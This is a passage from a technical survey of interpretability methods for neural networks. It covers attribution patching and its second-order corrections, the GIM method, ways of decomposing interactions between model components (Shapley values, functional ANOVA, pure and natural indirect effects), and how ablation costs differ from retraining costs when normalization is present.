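The two-dimensional example shows how much this can miss. Suppose the component writes 0 in the second coordinate and a patch makes it write 4, which lowers the logit gap from 2.83 to 1.70. The gap peaks at 0, so its gradient there is zero.

| Method | Estimated change in the gap |
|---|---|
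| Gradient only | 0 |
| Gradient and second derivative | −2.51 |
| The same in five smaller steps | −1.17 |
| Actual patch | −1.13 |

The component looks inert based on the gradient alone. Adding the second derivative overestimates its effect, because the gap falls less steeply as the component's output grows. Taking smaller steps removes most of this error.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose both corrections and investigate where the error comes from. It could come from the component itself, since an MLP neuron passes its input through a curved activation function, or from everything after it, as in the example, where all the curvature comes from the final normalization. They compared the curvature of the neuron's own function with that of the whole route from the neuron to the output. The whole route's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were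 practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

They therefore conclude that the downstream network is the main source of error. Another of their results complicates this for neurons. The second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% when they patched a neuron's input, but by only 2–7% when they patched its output. Both patches pass through the same later layers, so the neuron's own function must contribute substantially to the difference.

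For attention heads, they compared the estimates with actual patches. The errors below are averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With second derivative | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
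| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

Pythia-410M shows the same overshoot as the example. In the other models, the correction works well for indirect objects but does little for factual recall. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between the two activations, should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Gemma's factual recall, it leaves an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step method does. Because the two methods follow the curve in different ways and agree this closely, both probably follow it accurately, so curvature is unlikely to explain the remaining error.

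Such errors can make a search for important components miss one. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, which detects duplicate tokens in the indirect object task, has the seventh-largest effect when patched. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads would omit it. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate, and use the ratio as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. A component with a gradient estimate of exactly zero is always flagged, which is sensible because a zero gradient is weak evidence that a component is inert.

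### GIM

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the gradient so that components that compensate for each other don't hide each other's influence. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass.

GIM treats the normalization scales as constants, which removes the compensation from rescaling. It also recomputes each attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. Suppose two tokens with the same useful value have weights of 0.495 each, and a third, useless token has 0.01. The gradient for either useful token's score is proportional to 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005, so it is nearly zero. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.031. This makes each score's influence visible, though it is still much smaller than their joint effect.

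The third change, gradient normalization, halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input $x=3$ with a query of $4x$ and a key of $5x$. Their product is 180, so setting $x$ to zero reduces it by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the effects through the query and the key in full, and halving it gives the correct value of 180.

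The answer is right for removing the whole input, but not for removing part of it. Suppose one component contributes 1 to $x$ and another contributes 2.

| Removed | Actual drop | Ordinary gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component that writes 1 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| The component that writes 2 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| Both | 180 | 360 | 180 |

The halved estimates add up to the joint effect, but neither matches the effect of removing its component alone. If a component feeds only the query, the query-key product is linear in that component's output, so the ordinary gradient is exact and halving it is a mistake. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that feed the query and key unequally.

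MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues used to test GIM, builds circuits from the highest-scoring connections and ablates everything else. Its CPR metric is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, averaged over circuit sizes. Its CMD metric is the average distance of that share from 1, so lower is better.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.75 |
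| Attribution patching of connections | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that oppose it. GIM's lead therefore shows that it separates helpful components from harmful ones well. On CMD, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model, GIM only ties with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding harmful components and including them in the circuit.

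They measured the gain from each part of GIM on a different task, scoring the words of a prompt, because it is cheaper to run. Comprehensiveness is the relative drop in the model's output as one replaces the highest-scoring words first. Sufficiency is the drop when one starts with the lowest-scoring words, which should be small. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
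|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Only the raised temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Only frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Only gradient normalization | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GIM without the raised temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without gradient normalization | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Frozen normalization and gradient normalization each produce little or moderate gain alone, but together they produce nearly all of GIM's improvement. The raised temperature, the part designed for attention self-repair, adds very little on average. Edin and colleagues expect these results to carry over to circuits, but the benchmark scores are only for the full method, so the temperature could matter more for circuits.

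GIM's scores should not be used to estimate the effect of removing a single component. Zhang and Wang compared them with the effects of patching one head at a time, and GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. This is compatible with GIM's success on the benchmark, which tests a circuit by ablating many connections at once.

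## How much of an interaction belongs to one component?

When one component's effect depends on another, removing both changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. We might try to divide the joint effect fairly, so that each component gets a score for what it does by itself. The two-dimensional normalization example is small enough to show what this involves.

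### A game with two players

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the two players are the inert part of the stream, which writes $(0,4)$, and the rest of the model, which writes $(3,0)$. A group's payoff is the logit gap between tokens $A$ and $B$ when only that group writes.

| Who writes | Stream | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
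| Only the inert part | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Only the rest of the model | (3, 0) | 2.83 |
| Both | (3, 4) | 1.70 |

Normalizing an empty stream would mean dividing by zero, but real models add a tiny constant to the normalization scale, so the gap is 0.

The inert part's score depends on when it is added. Adding it to an empty stream changes the gap by 0. Adding it after the rest of the model changes the gap by 1.70 − 2.83 = −1.13, which is also what an ordinary ablation measures. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing payoffs, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts there are two orders, so the inert part gets (0 − 1.13)/2 = −0.57 and the rest of the model gets (2.83 + 1.70)/2 = 2.26. These sum to the full gap of 1.70, up to rounding.

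Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, recall another way to compute the Shapley value. Each group has a dividend, the part of its payoff that the smaller groups within it do not explain, and its members share that dividend equally. Here the dividend is 2.83 for the rest of the model, 0 for the inert part and −1.13 for the pair, so each part's share of the pair's dividend is half of −1.13.

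No measurement can show which score is right. Let $x$ be 1 if the rest of the model writes and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the same for the inert part. Two formulas for the gap are

$$v=2.83\,x-1.13\,xy,$$

$$v=1.13+2.26\,(x-\tfrac12)-0.57\,(y-\tfrac12)-1.13\,(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12).$$

In the first formula the inert part has no effect of its own, and in the second it has an effect of −0.57. Both formulas give the same results for all four runs, and no other runs are possible, so measuring the gaps more precisely would not distinguish them. They also have the same coefficient on the product, −1.13, which is the interaction. They differ in how much of the interaction they assign to the inert part alone.

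All three scores come from one rule. If the rest of the model is present with probability $p$, the inert part changes the gap by $-1.13\,p$ on average. Setting $p$ to 0, ½ and 1 gives 0, −0.57 and −1.13. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how often to assume the rest of the model is present. The right choice for predicting what happens when a working model loses the component is $p = 1$.

The value for $p=\tfrac12$ matches the Shapley value only because there are two parts. If an effect needs three parts together, the Shapley value gives each part a third of it. Averaging over all combinations of the other two gives each part only a quarter, because both are present in only one of the four combinations.

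### Functional ANOVA and purification

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, dealt with the same ambiguity in statistical models that add up the effects of single variables and of pairs. Such a model has the form

$$F(X)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(X_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(X_i,X_j)+\dots$$

Moving an amount from a pair term into a single-variable term can leave every prediction unchanged, so the predictions don't determine the terms. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to Hoeffding in 1948, fixes the terms by requiring each one to average to zero over each of its variables. The constant $f_0$ is then the overall mean, and the main effect $f_i$ is the average of $F$ over all the other variables, minus that mean.

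Purification rewrites a model in this form. For a table of pair effects, Lengerich and colleagues subtract each row's average from the row and add it to the main effect of the variable that labels the rows. They do the same with the columns, then move the averages of the main effects into the constant. One pass is enough if all cells have equal weight. Otherwise, they repeat the passes until almost nothing is left to move.

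Take $f=xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The mean is ¼, because the product is 1 in one case out of four. Averaging over $y$ gives $x/2$, so the main effect of $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\tfrac12)$, and likewise for $y$. What remains is the interaction:

$$xy=\tfrac14+\tfrac12(x-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12)+(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12).$$

Now let $x$ and $y$ be −1 or 1 with equal chance, so that both have mean zero. Averaging $xy$ over $y$ gives zero whatever $x$ is. Both main effects vanish, and the whole function is interaction. The general formula for independent variables with means $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

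$$xy=\mu\nu+\nu(x-\mu)+\mu(y-\nu)+(x-\mu)(y-\nu).$$

| Values of $x$ and $y$ | Coefficient of each main effect | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, with a 90% chance of 1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0 or 1, with a 50% chance of 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 or 1, with a 10% chance of 1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| −1 or 1, with equal chance | 0 | 100% |

The function is the same in every row, so a claim that two variables "mostly interact" is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution, as Lengerich and colleagues stress. When they imitated COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the choice of distribution changed the size of main effects and occasionally their sign.

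Purification still rules out some misreadings. For two variables that are 0 or 1, "and" is $xy$ and "or" is $x+y-xy$. When all four input combinations are equally likely, the two functions have the same main effects and their interactions differ only in sign, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

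The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. If $x$ and $y$ are positive, they interact in the product $xy$ but not in its logarithm, since $\log(xy)=\log x+\log y$. Similarly, two components that raise the logits of different competing answers can interact in the correct answer's probability without interacting in any logit.

### When components depend on each other

A model's components are seldom independent, since they compute their outputs from the same prompt and often from one another. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, propose a definition of interaction for this case. They developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. For a function of two variables, the interaction at particular values $x$ and $y$ is

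$$\omega(x,y)=f(x,y)-\mathbb E_Y f(x,Y)-\mathbb E_X f(X,y)+2\,\mathbb E_X\mathbb E_Y f(X,Y)-\mathbb E_{(X,Y)}f(X,Y).$$

In $\mathbb E_X\mathbb E_Y$, the two values come from separate prompts, as in resample ablation. In $\mathbb E_{(X,Y)}$ they come from the same prompt. For $f=xy$, this reduces to the Wick product, a tool from probability theory:

$$\omega(x,y)=(x-\mathbb E X)(y-\mathbb E Y)-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

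The interaction measures how much more the two values go together on this input than they do on average. Suppose each of two components writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always agree. Their covariance is ¼, so the interaction is zero on every prompt that occurs. It is −½ at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which only an intervention can produce.

The Redwood version requires only that the interaction average to zero over pairs of values from the same prompt. When the variables are dependent, strict purification also requires the interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of $x$ alone and every function of $y$ alone. Suppose the pairs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The main effect of $x$ in $xy$ then has a coefficient of 0.60 in the Redwood version and 0.45 under the strict condition, so people who agree on the distribution can still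 divide the interaction differently.

Mathematicians have long known that the strict version has a unique solution under mild conditions, but not what its terms look like. Ferrere and colleagues construct these terms explicitly for continuous variables, using functions weighted by the inverse of the probability density. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses a similar weighting for variables with finitely many values. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) addresses variables that are either present or absent, with any distribution. Computing the decomposition from data remains hard, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls it an open problem in practice when the inputs are dependent.

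Ferrere and colleagues also assume that no combination of values in the range is too rare. Model components can easily violate this assumption. If two components always have the same value, no ordinary run contains $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the data don't determine how much of the effect belongs to each. An ablation produces the missing combinations, but the experimenter must then decide how much weight to give them.

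*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three versions of functional ANOVA by what replaces the variables outside a group. The baseline version uses fixed values, the marginal version draws values without regard to those in the group, and the conditional version draws values that fit those in the group. These options resemble replacing an ablated component's output with a constant, a resampled output or a matched one.

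### What replacing a component in a clean run measures

Counterfactual ablation gives each component two states, its output on the original prompt and its output on the partner prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ablation result contains an interaction. The paper treats the component $M$ as one player and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream as the other.

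Let $a$ be the original prompt and $a'$ its partner. $Y(a)$ is the output on $a$, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the output on $a$ when $M$ writes what it would write on $a'$. The definitions are

$$\mathrm{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a'),\qquad \mathrm{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a')),$$

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a'),$$

and it follows directly that $\mathrm{NIE}=\mathrm{PIE}+\mathrm{INT}$.

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the increase in the output when an experimenter restores the component's original output in a run on the partner prompt. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the decrease in the output when the experimenter replaces the component in a run on the original prompt. The mediated interaction (INT) is the difference between PIE and NIE. In the two-player game, PIE is the component's score for joining first and NIE is its score for joining last. NIE is also the component's total effect as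 we have used the term so far, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "total effect" for the change from switching the whole prompt, $Y(a)-Y(a')$.

The algebra gives no reason to treat PIE as more basic than NIE, although the word "pure" suggests that PIE is the component's real effect and that the interaction contaminates NIE. One could equally take NIE as the basic quantity and write $\mathrm{PIE}=\mathrm{NIE}-\mathrm{INT}$. The names are also unsettled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect is the quantity they call the pure one.

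PIE also depends on the partner prompt in a way that NIE may not. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the original stream is $(3,4)$, the inert part writes nothing on the partner prompt, and only what the rest of the model writes there varies.

| Stream on the partner prompt | PIE of the inert part | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| (1, 0) | −2.14 | +1.01 | −1.13 |
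| (3, 0) | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |

The ablation has the same effect in every row, but the division between pure effect and interaction changes completely, and the interaction changes sign. In the last row, the rest of the stream is the same on both prompts, so the entire effect counts as pure, even though the ablation still acts only by changing the normalization scale. An interaction of zero therefore shows only that the component had the same effect in the two contexts the experiment compared. The component may still act through normalization or attention.

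To see what controls the size of the interaction, let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function from the stream to the output measure. Starting from the stream $z'$ on the partner prompt, define $g(s,t)=\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)$. The four runs are the four corners of a square, and

$$\mathrm{INT}=g(1,1)-g(1,0)-g(0,1)+g(0,0)=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt=\delta_M^\top\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

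where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four streams. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if their effects on $\Psi$ simply add up, as they do when everything downstream is linear apart from a constant. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

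This explains why similar prompts give small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by PIE and by NIE. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the partner prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the partner prompt used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was 0.15.

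It also suggests caution about benchmarks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was practically zero. A method can do well on these benchmarks without being tested on the couplings in a trained model.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tries to quantify how nonlinear real layers are. He derives a bound on how strongly an attention head's output responds to a change in one key or value, and it held at all twelve places he tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. He has not chained the bound across layers. His term for a head and the MLP in the same layer measures the error from assuming that the MLP's output stays the same after the head is removed. That error can be large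 even if the MLP is perfectly linear, in which case INT would be zero.

### Interactions in the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed all three quantities for the heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the partner prompt had three new names. The table gives changes in the logit difference for ten of the circuit's 26 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

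| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.82 | −0.44 | 0.38 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
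| L0H10 | Duplicate token | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate token | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads, but most of that effect disappears when one replaces the head in the original run, and it ranks 12th by NIE. L9H6 ranks second by PIE but 142nd by NIE, so an ordinary ablation makes it look harmful even though it copies the right name. Sharing the interaction equally between L9H9 and the rest of the model would give L9H9 a score of 1.43, which neither run produces.

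The duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. They matter in the original run but have almost no positive effect when restored in the partner run, so nearly all of their contribution counts as interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the partner prompt has no repeated name for these heads to act on. The new names probably contribute too, because the partner prompt contains neither of the two names used in the score. A head that only steers attention therefore has no correct name to steer it toward, while a name mover's restored output already contains the name.

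These are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE exceeds the size of its mean.

Groups of heads interact as well. For two groups $A$ and $B$, let $\Delta$ be the drop in the logit difference after an ablation. Their cross-interaction is

$$I_{AB}=\Delta(A\cup B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B).$$

The interaction between two groups is positive if they can stand in for each other, because removing both does more damage than the separate removals added together. It is negative if the groups form a chain, because removing either one already does much of the damage of removing both.

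Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result. When the circuit is intact, the 118 heads outside it contribute to the right answer, and removing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit is ablated, they contribute to the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by about 1.08. The cross-interaction is −2.52, which can't be predicted from the effect of either group alone.

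Vaidyanathan and colleagues also try to infer a head's role from the sign of its interaction (INT). In this circuit, name movers and most backup name movers have a negative INT, while the heads that pass on information about the repeated name have a positive one. But INT compares a head with the whole rest of the model, so it cannot identify which other heads are responsible for the interaction. In their results, four backup heads resemble name movers and have a negative INT, but three of the four have practically the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. The effect of L10H2, whose INT is only −0.07, grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed.

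### Report the interaction or purify it?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions rather than trying to remove them. Their main evidence is that the ranking of heads changes with the measure and the prompts. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads but not L9H6. The list by PIE includes the name movers but only one of those nine. Making the prompts more similar by swapping names shrinks the interactions, but all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by NIE.

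Lengerich and colleagues found that people can describe the same model in contradictory ways if they may leave any amount of a main effect inside an interaction. Purification removes this ambiguity once they agree on a distribution, which is one argument for using purified scores. When the variables are independent, the purified terms are also uncorrelated, so each accounts for a separate share of the variance.

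Purified terms can also correspond to something a model uses. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that name the start and end of one period, such as January 13 and March 13, and then the start of a second period of the same length, such as May 13. The model has to give the month in which the second period ends, which depends on the three months in the prompt. They varied these months independently, then used functional ANOVA to split the residual stream at the last token into a mean, a part for each month, a part for each pair of months and a part for all three.

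Removing the part for the first two months, which reflects the interval between them, did the most harm around layers 15 to 17. After layer 17, removing the three-way part did the most harm. The parts for the other two pairs were just as neatly organized, but removing them barely affected the answers. In later layers, keeping only the mean and the three-way part gave better answers than leaving the stream unchanged. Separating main effects from interactions is therefore useful here, but finding out which parts matter still requires an intervention.

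In that experiment, however, the variables were words in a prompt, and Arora and colleagues chose their distribution. Experimenters have no such choice with components. Nobody runs GPT-2 with a random half of its heads missing, so a purified score that gives those runs equal weight measures something few people want to know. The inert part's −0.57 is the average of its effect in the working model and its effect in an empty one. Reporting PIE, INT and the partner prompt separates these two effects, and readers who want a Shapley value for the component against the rest of the model can compute it as $\mathrm{PIE}+\tfrac12\mathrm{INT}$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore have the better argument for components. Purification makes more sense when the experimenter controls the variables and can defend their distribution.

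### The cost of testing combinations

A complete account of the interactions requires running the model with every combination of components ablated. The 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million combinations, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$. Testing only pairs takes 10,296 joint ablations, and triples take another 487,344. Larger models have thousands of heads and many more neurons, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider an exact search intractable.

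Testing whether a set of components interacts at all takes much less compute. In a companion post, MacLeod and colleagues say that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming they are zero, and suggest ablating the whole set once and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of the single ablations. If the two differ, some of the components interact, though the test does not identify which ones. If they agree, the interactions are either absent or cancel out.

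*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes such a comparison for large groups of heads that help a model predict repeated text. It splits each group into the five heads that behave most like induction heads and all the others. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the separate effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of the whole group, which is a negative interaction by the formula above.

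To find the interacting pairs without testing each one, an experimenter can change many components at once and solve for the separate effects afterward. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, models the response to an intervention as

$$y(a)\approx\sum_i a_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}a_ia_j\,\Gamma_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly the intervention changes component $i$, $x_i$ is that component's own effect and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair. Each run gives one equation. If most of the unknowns are zero, far fewer equations than unknowns can be enough. SPEX and ProxySPEX use the same principle to find interactions among words and attention heads.

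Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components, which gives 64 single effects and 2,016 pairs. He planted four nonzero terms: two single effects, a pair that represented redundancy, and a pair whose members did nothing unless both changed. The last pair is hard for ordinary methods to detect because gradients and single-component tests give zero for both members.

Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variance on new interventions, even with 256 measurements. With pair terms, a standard algorithm for sparse problems found the planted pairs and explained at least 95% of the variance after 64 measurements, or 72 with stronger interventions. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. With access to gradients, one ordinary backward pass and 12 to 24 Hessian-vector products were enough. Each product shows how the gradient changes along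 a chosen direction.

The conditions were favorable because only four of 2,080 terms mattered, the response was exactly quadratic, and Erramilli knew which units to treat as components. A different choice of units can make an interaction appear or disappear. He used Tracr to compile programs that detect an A followed by a B. The compiled model has a coordinate for "AB detected", and describing the output with that coordinate requires no interaction. When he described the same computation using only the previous and current tokens, the single effects of these two variables explained about half of the variance, and explaining the rest required their product.

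In GPT-2 small, Erramilli measured interactions between whole groups of heads on the indirect object task, averaged over eight sentence patterns.

| Groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backup name movers | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backup and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers, rather than the better-known one between the name movers and their backups. With mean ablation, removing the two negative name movers alone raised the logit difference by 2.27. Removing both groups raised it by only 0.14, because the negative heads had little left to suppress once the name movers were gone. Pairwise interactions don't account for the whole effect, since a three-way interaction of 0.32 remained with mean ablation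 and 0.60 with zero ablation.

Erramilli then predicted the effect of removing arbitrary subsets of these heads. A model with separate effects for the three groups explained 75% of the variance on subsets not used to fit it. Adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89%, while adding the interaction with the backups instead raised it only to 77%. Erramilli points out that an interaction that is strong when two whole groups are removed can still add little to these predictions if few of the tested subsets remove nearly all of both groups.

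Adding pair terms does not always make predictions noticeably more accurate. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli changed the residual stream along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how strongly the model leaned toward refusing a request. Single effects explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding all 28 pair terms did not detectably reduce the average error. The experiment covered only eight directions and one behavior, so it is weak evidence about how often Qwen's heads or neurons interact.

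## Does a removal show what a model trained without the component would do?

Suppose that deleting a component from a trained model lowers its accuracy from 95% to 55%. The model evidently relies on the component. One might also conclude that the task requires it, so that a model built without it would do badly too. That is a separate claim, and testing it means training such a model. The two costs are

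$$\text{ablation cost}=\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{same model, component deleted}),$$

$$\text{retraining cost}=\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{model trained without the component}).$$

A model that loses a component after training can behave very differently from one trained without it. Barbero and colleagues' small transformers broke down when the beginning-of-sequence token they had been trained with was removed, but models trained without a fixed first token performed almost as well as models that had the token. Similarly, GPT-2 depends on its LayerNorms until it is fine-tuned to work without them.

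Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured both costs in convolutional networks and traced most of the difference between them to normalization.

### Normalization along a sequence

These networks label every position of a sequence. In the main task, the sequence is 4,096 positions along a simulated chromosome, and the network classifies each position by which of two populations it came from. A convolution computes its output at a position from a fixed window of neighbors. Stacking convolutions widens the window, and the total width is called the receptive field. Tian's full network has nine blocks and a receptive field of 2,049 positions, while the first block alone has a receptive field of 9. Each block adds its output to a running sum, as transformer layers do.

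Engineers usually treat the receptive field as the limit of what the network can use at a position. But some convolutional networks compute the mean and scale for normalization over the whole sequence, which gives every position a summary of the entire input. Let $S$ be the set of $N$ entries pooled together, with mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. The layer standardizes each entry to $u_t=(x_t-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$ and outputs $z_t=\gamma u_t+\beta$. Its Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. It has a direct term for the effect of entry $t$ on its own output, and a cross term for the effect of any other entry $s$ on that output:

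$$\text{direct}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_S}\Big(1-\frac{1+u_t^2}{N}\Big),\qquad \text{cross}=-\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{1+u_tu_s}{N}.$$

In Tian's networks, $S$ covers 8 channels (numbers stored at each position) over 4,096 positions, so $N$ is 32,768. A typical cross term is therefore about 0.00003 times the direct term.

Each cross term is tiny, but together they sum to minus the direct term. Because the standardized entries average to zero, the fractions with $N$ in the denominator add up to exactly 1 over the whole set, which cancels the 1 in the direct term. This must happen because adding the same constant to every entry raises the mean by that constant and leaves $z_t$ unchanged. An experimenter who changes one position at a time would see only the tiny separate terms and dismiss the path.

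Real inputs can shift thousands of entries together. Suppose each position contributes +0.1 if it has the first label and −0.1 if it has the second, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. You can tell almost nothing about a position's label from its value alone. But if 90% of the 4,096 positions have the first label, the mean is about 0.08 with noise of only about 0.016, which is enough to identify the majority label almost with certainty. The layer subtracts this mean everywhere, so an otherwise nearly constant channel in the same group can carry the mean to the next convolution.

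Knowing the majority label helps most when labels come in long runs. If a sequence has $n$ label switches on average, always guessing the majority label gives an accuracy of about $\tfrac12+1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, which is a good approximation from about three switches upward. On a synthetic task with an average of 0.09 switches per sequence, the best possible accuracy using the whole sequence was 0.976. Tian estimated that 9 positions of context allow an accuracy of only about 0.548, but a one-block network with pooled normalization reached 0.967.

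Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, had already shown that normalization can carry information past the receptive field. They trained networks to output each position's place in a sequence of random noise. Networks with normalization pooled along the sequence could locate every position, while those without normalization could do so only near the ends, where the padding reveals the edge. They suggest that positions with overlapping windows pass information through the shared mean and scale over several layers. The summary that Tian describes needs only one.

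### Two costs for the same blocks

Tian deleted every block after the first, without further training, and compared the result with a one-block network trained from scratch on the same data. The table shows the accuracy lost at one difficulty level, averaged over three runs.

| How the network normalizes | Ablation cost | Retraining cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
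| Separately at each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| BatchNorm, with stored constants after training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence, one channel at a time | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence, in groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

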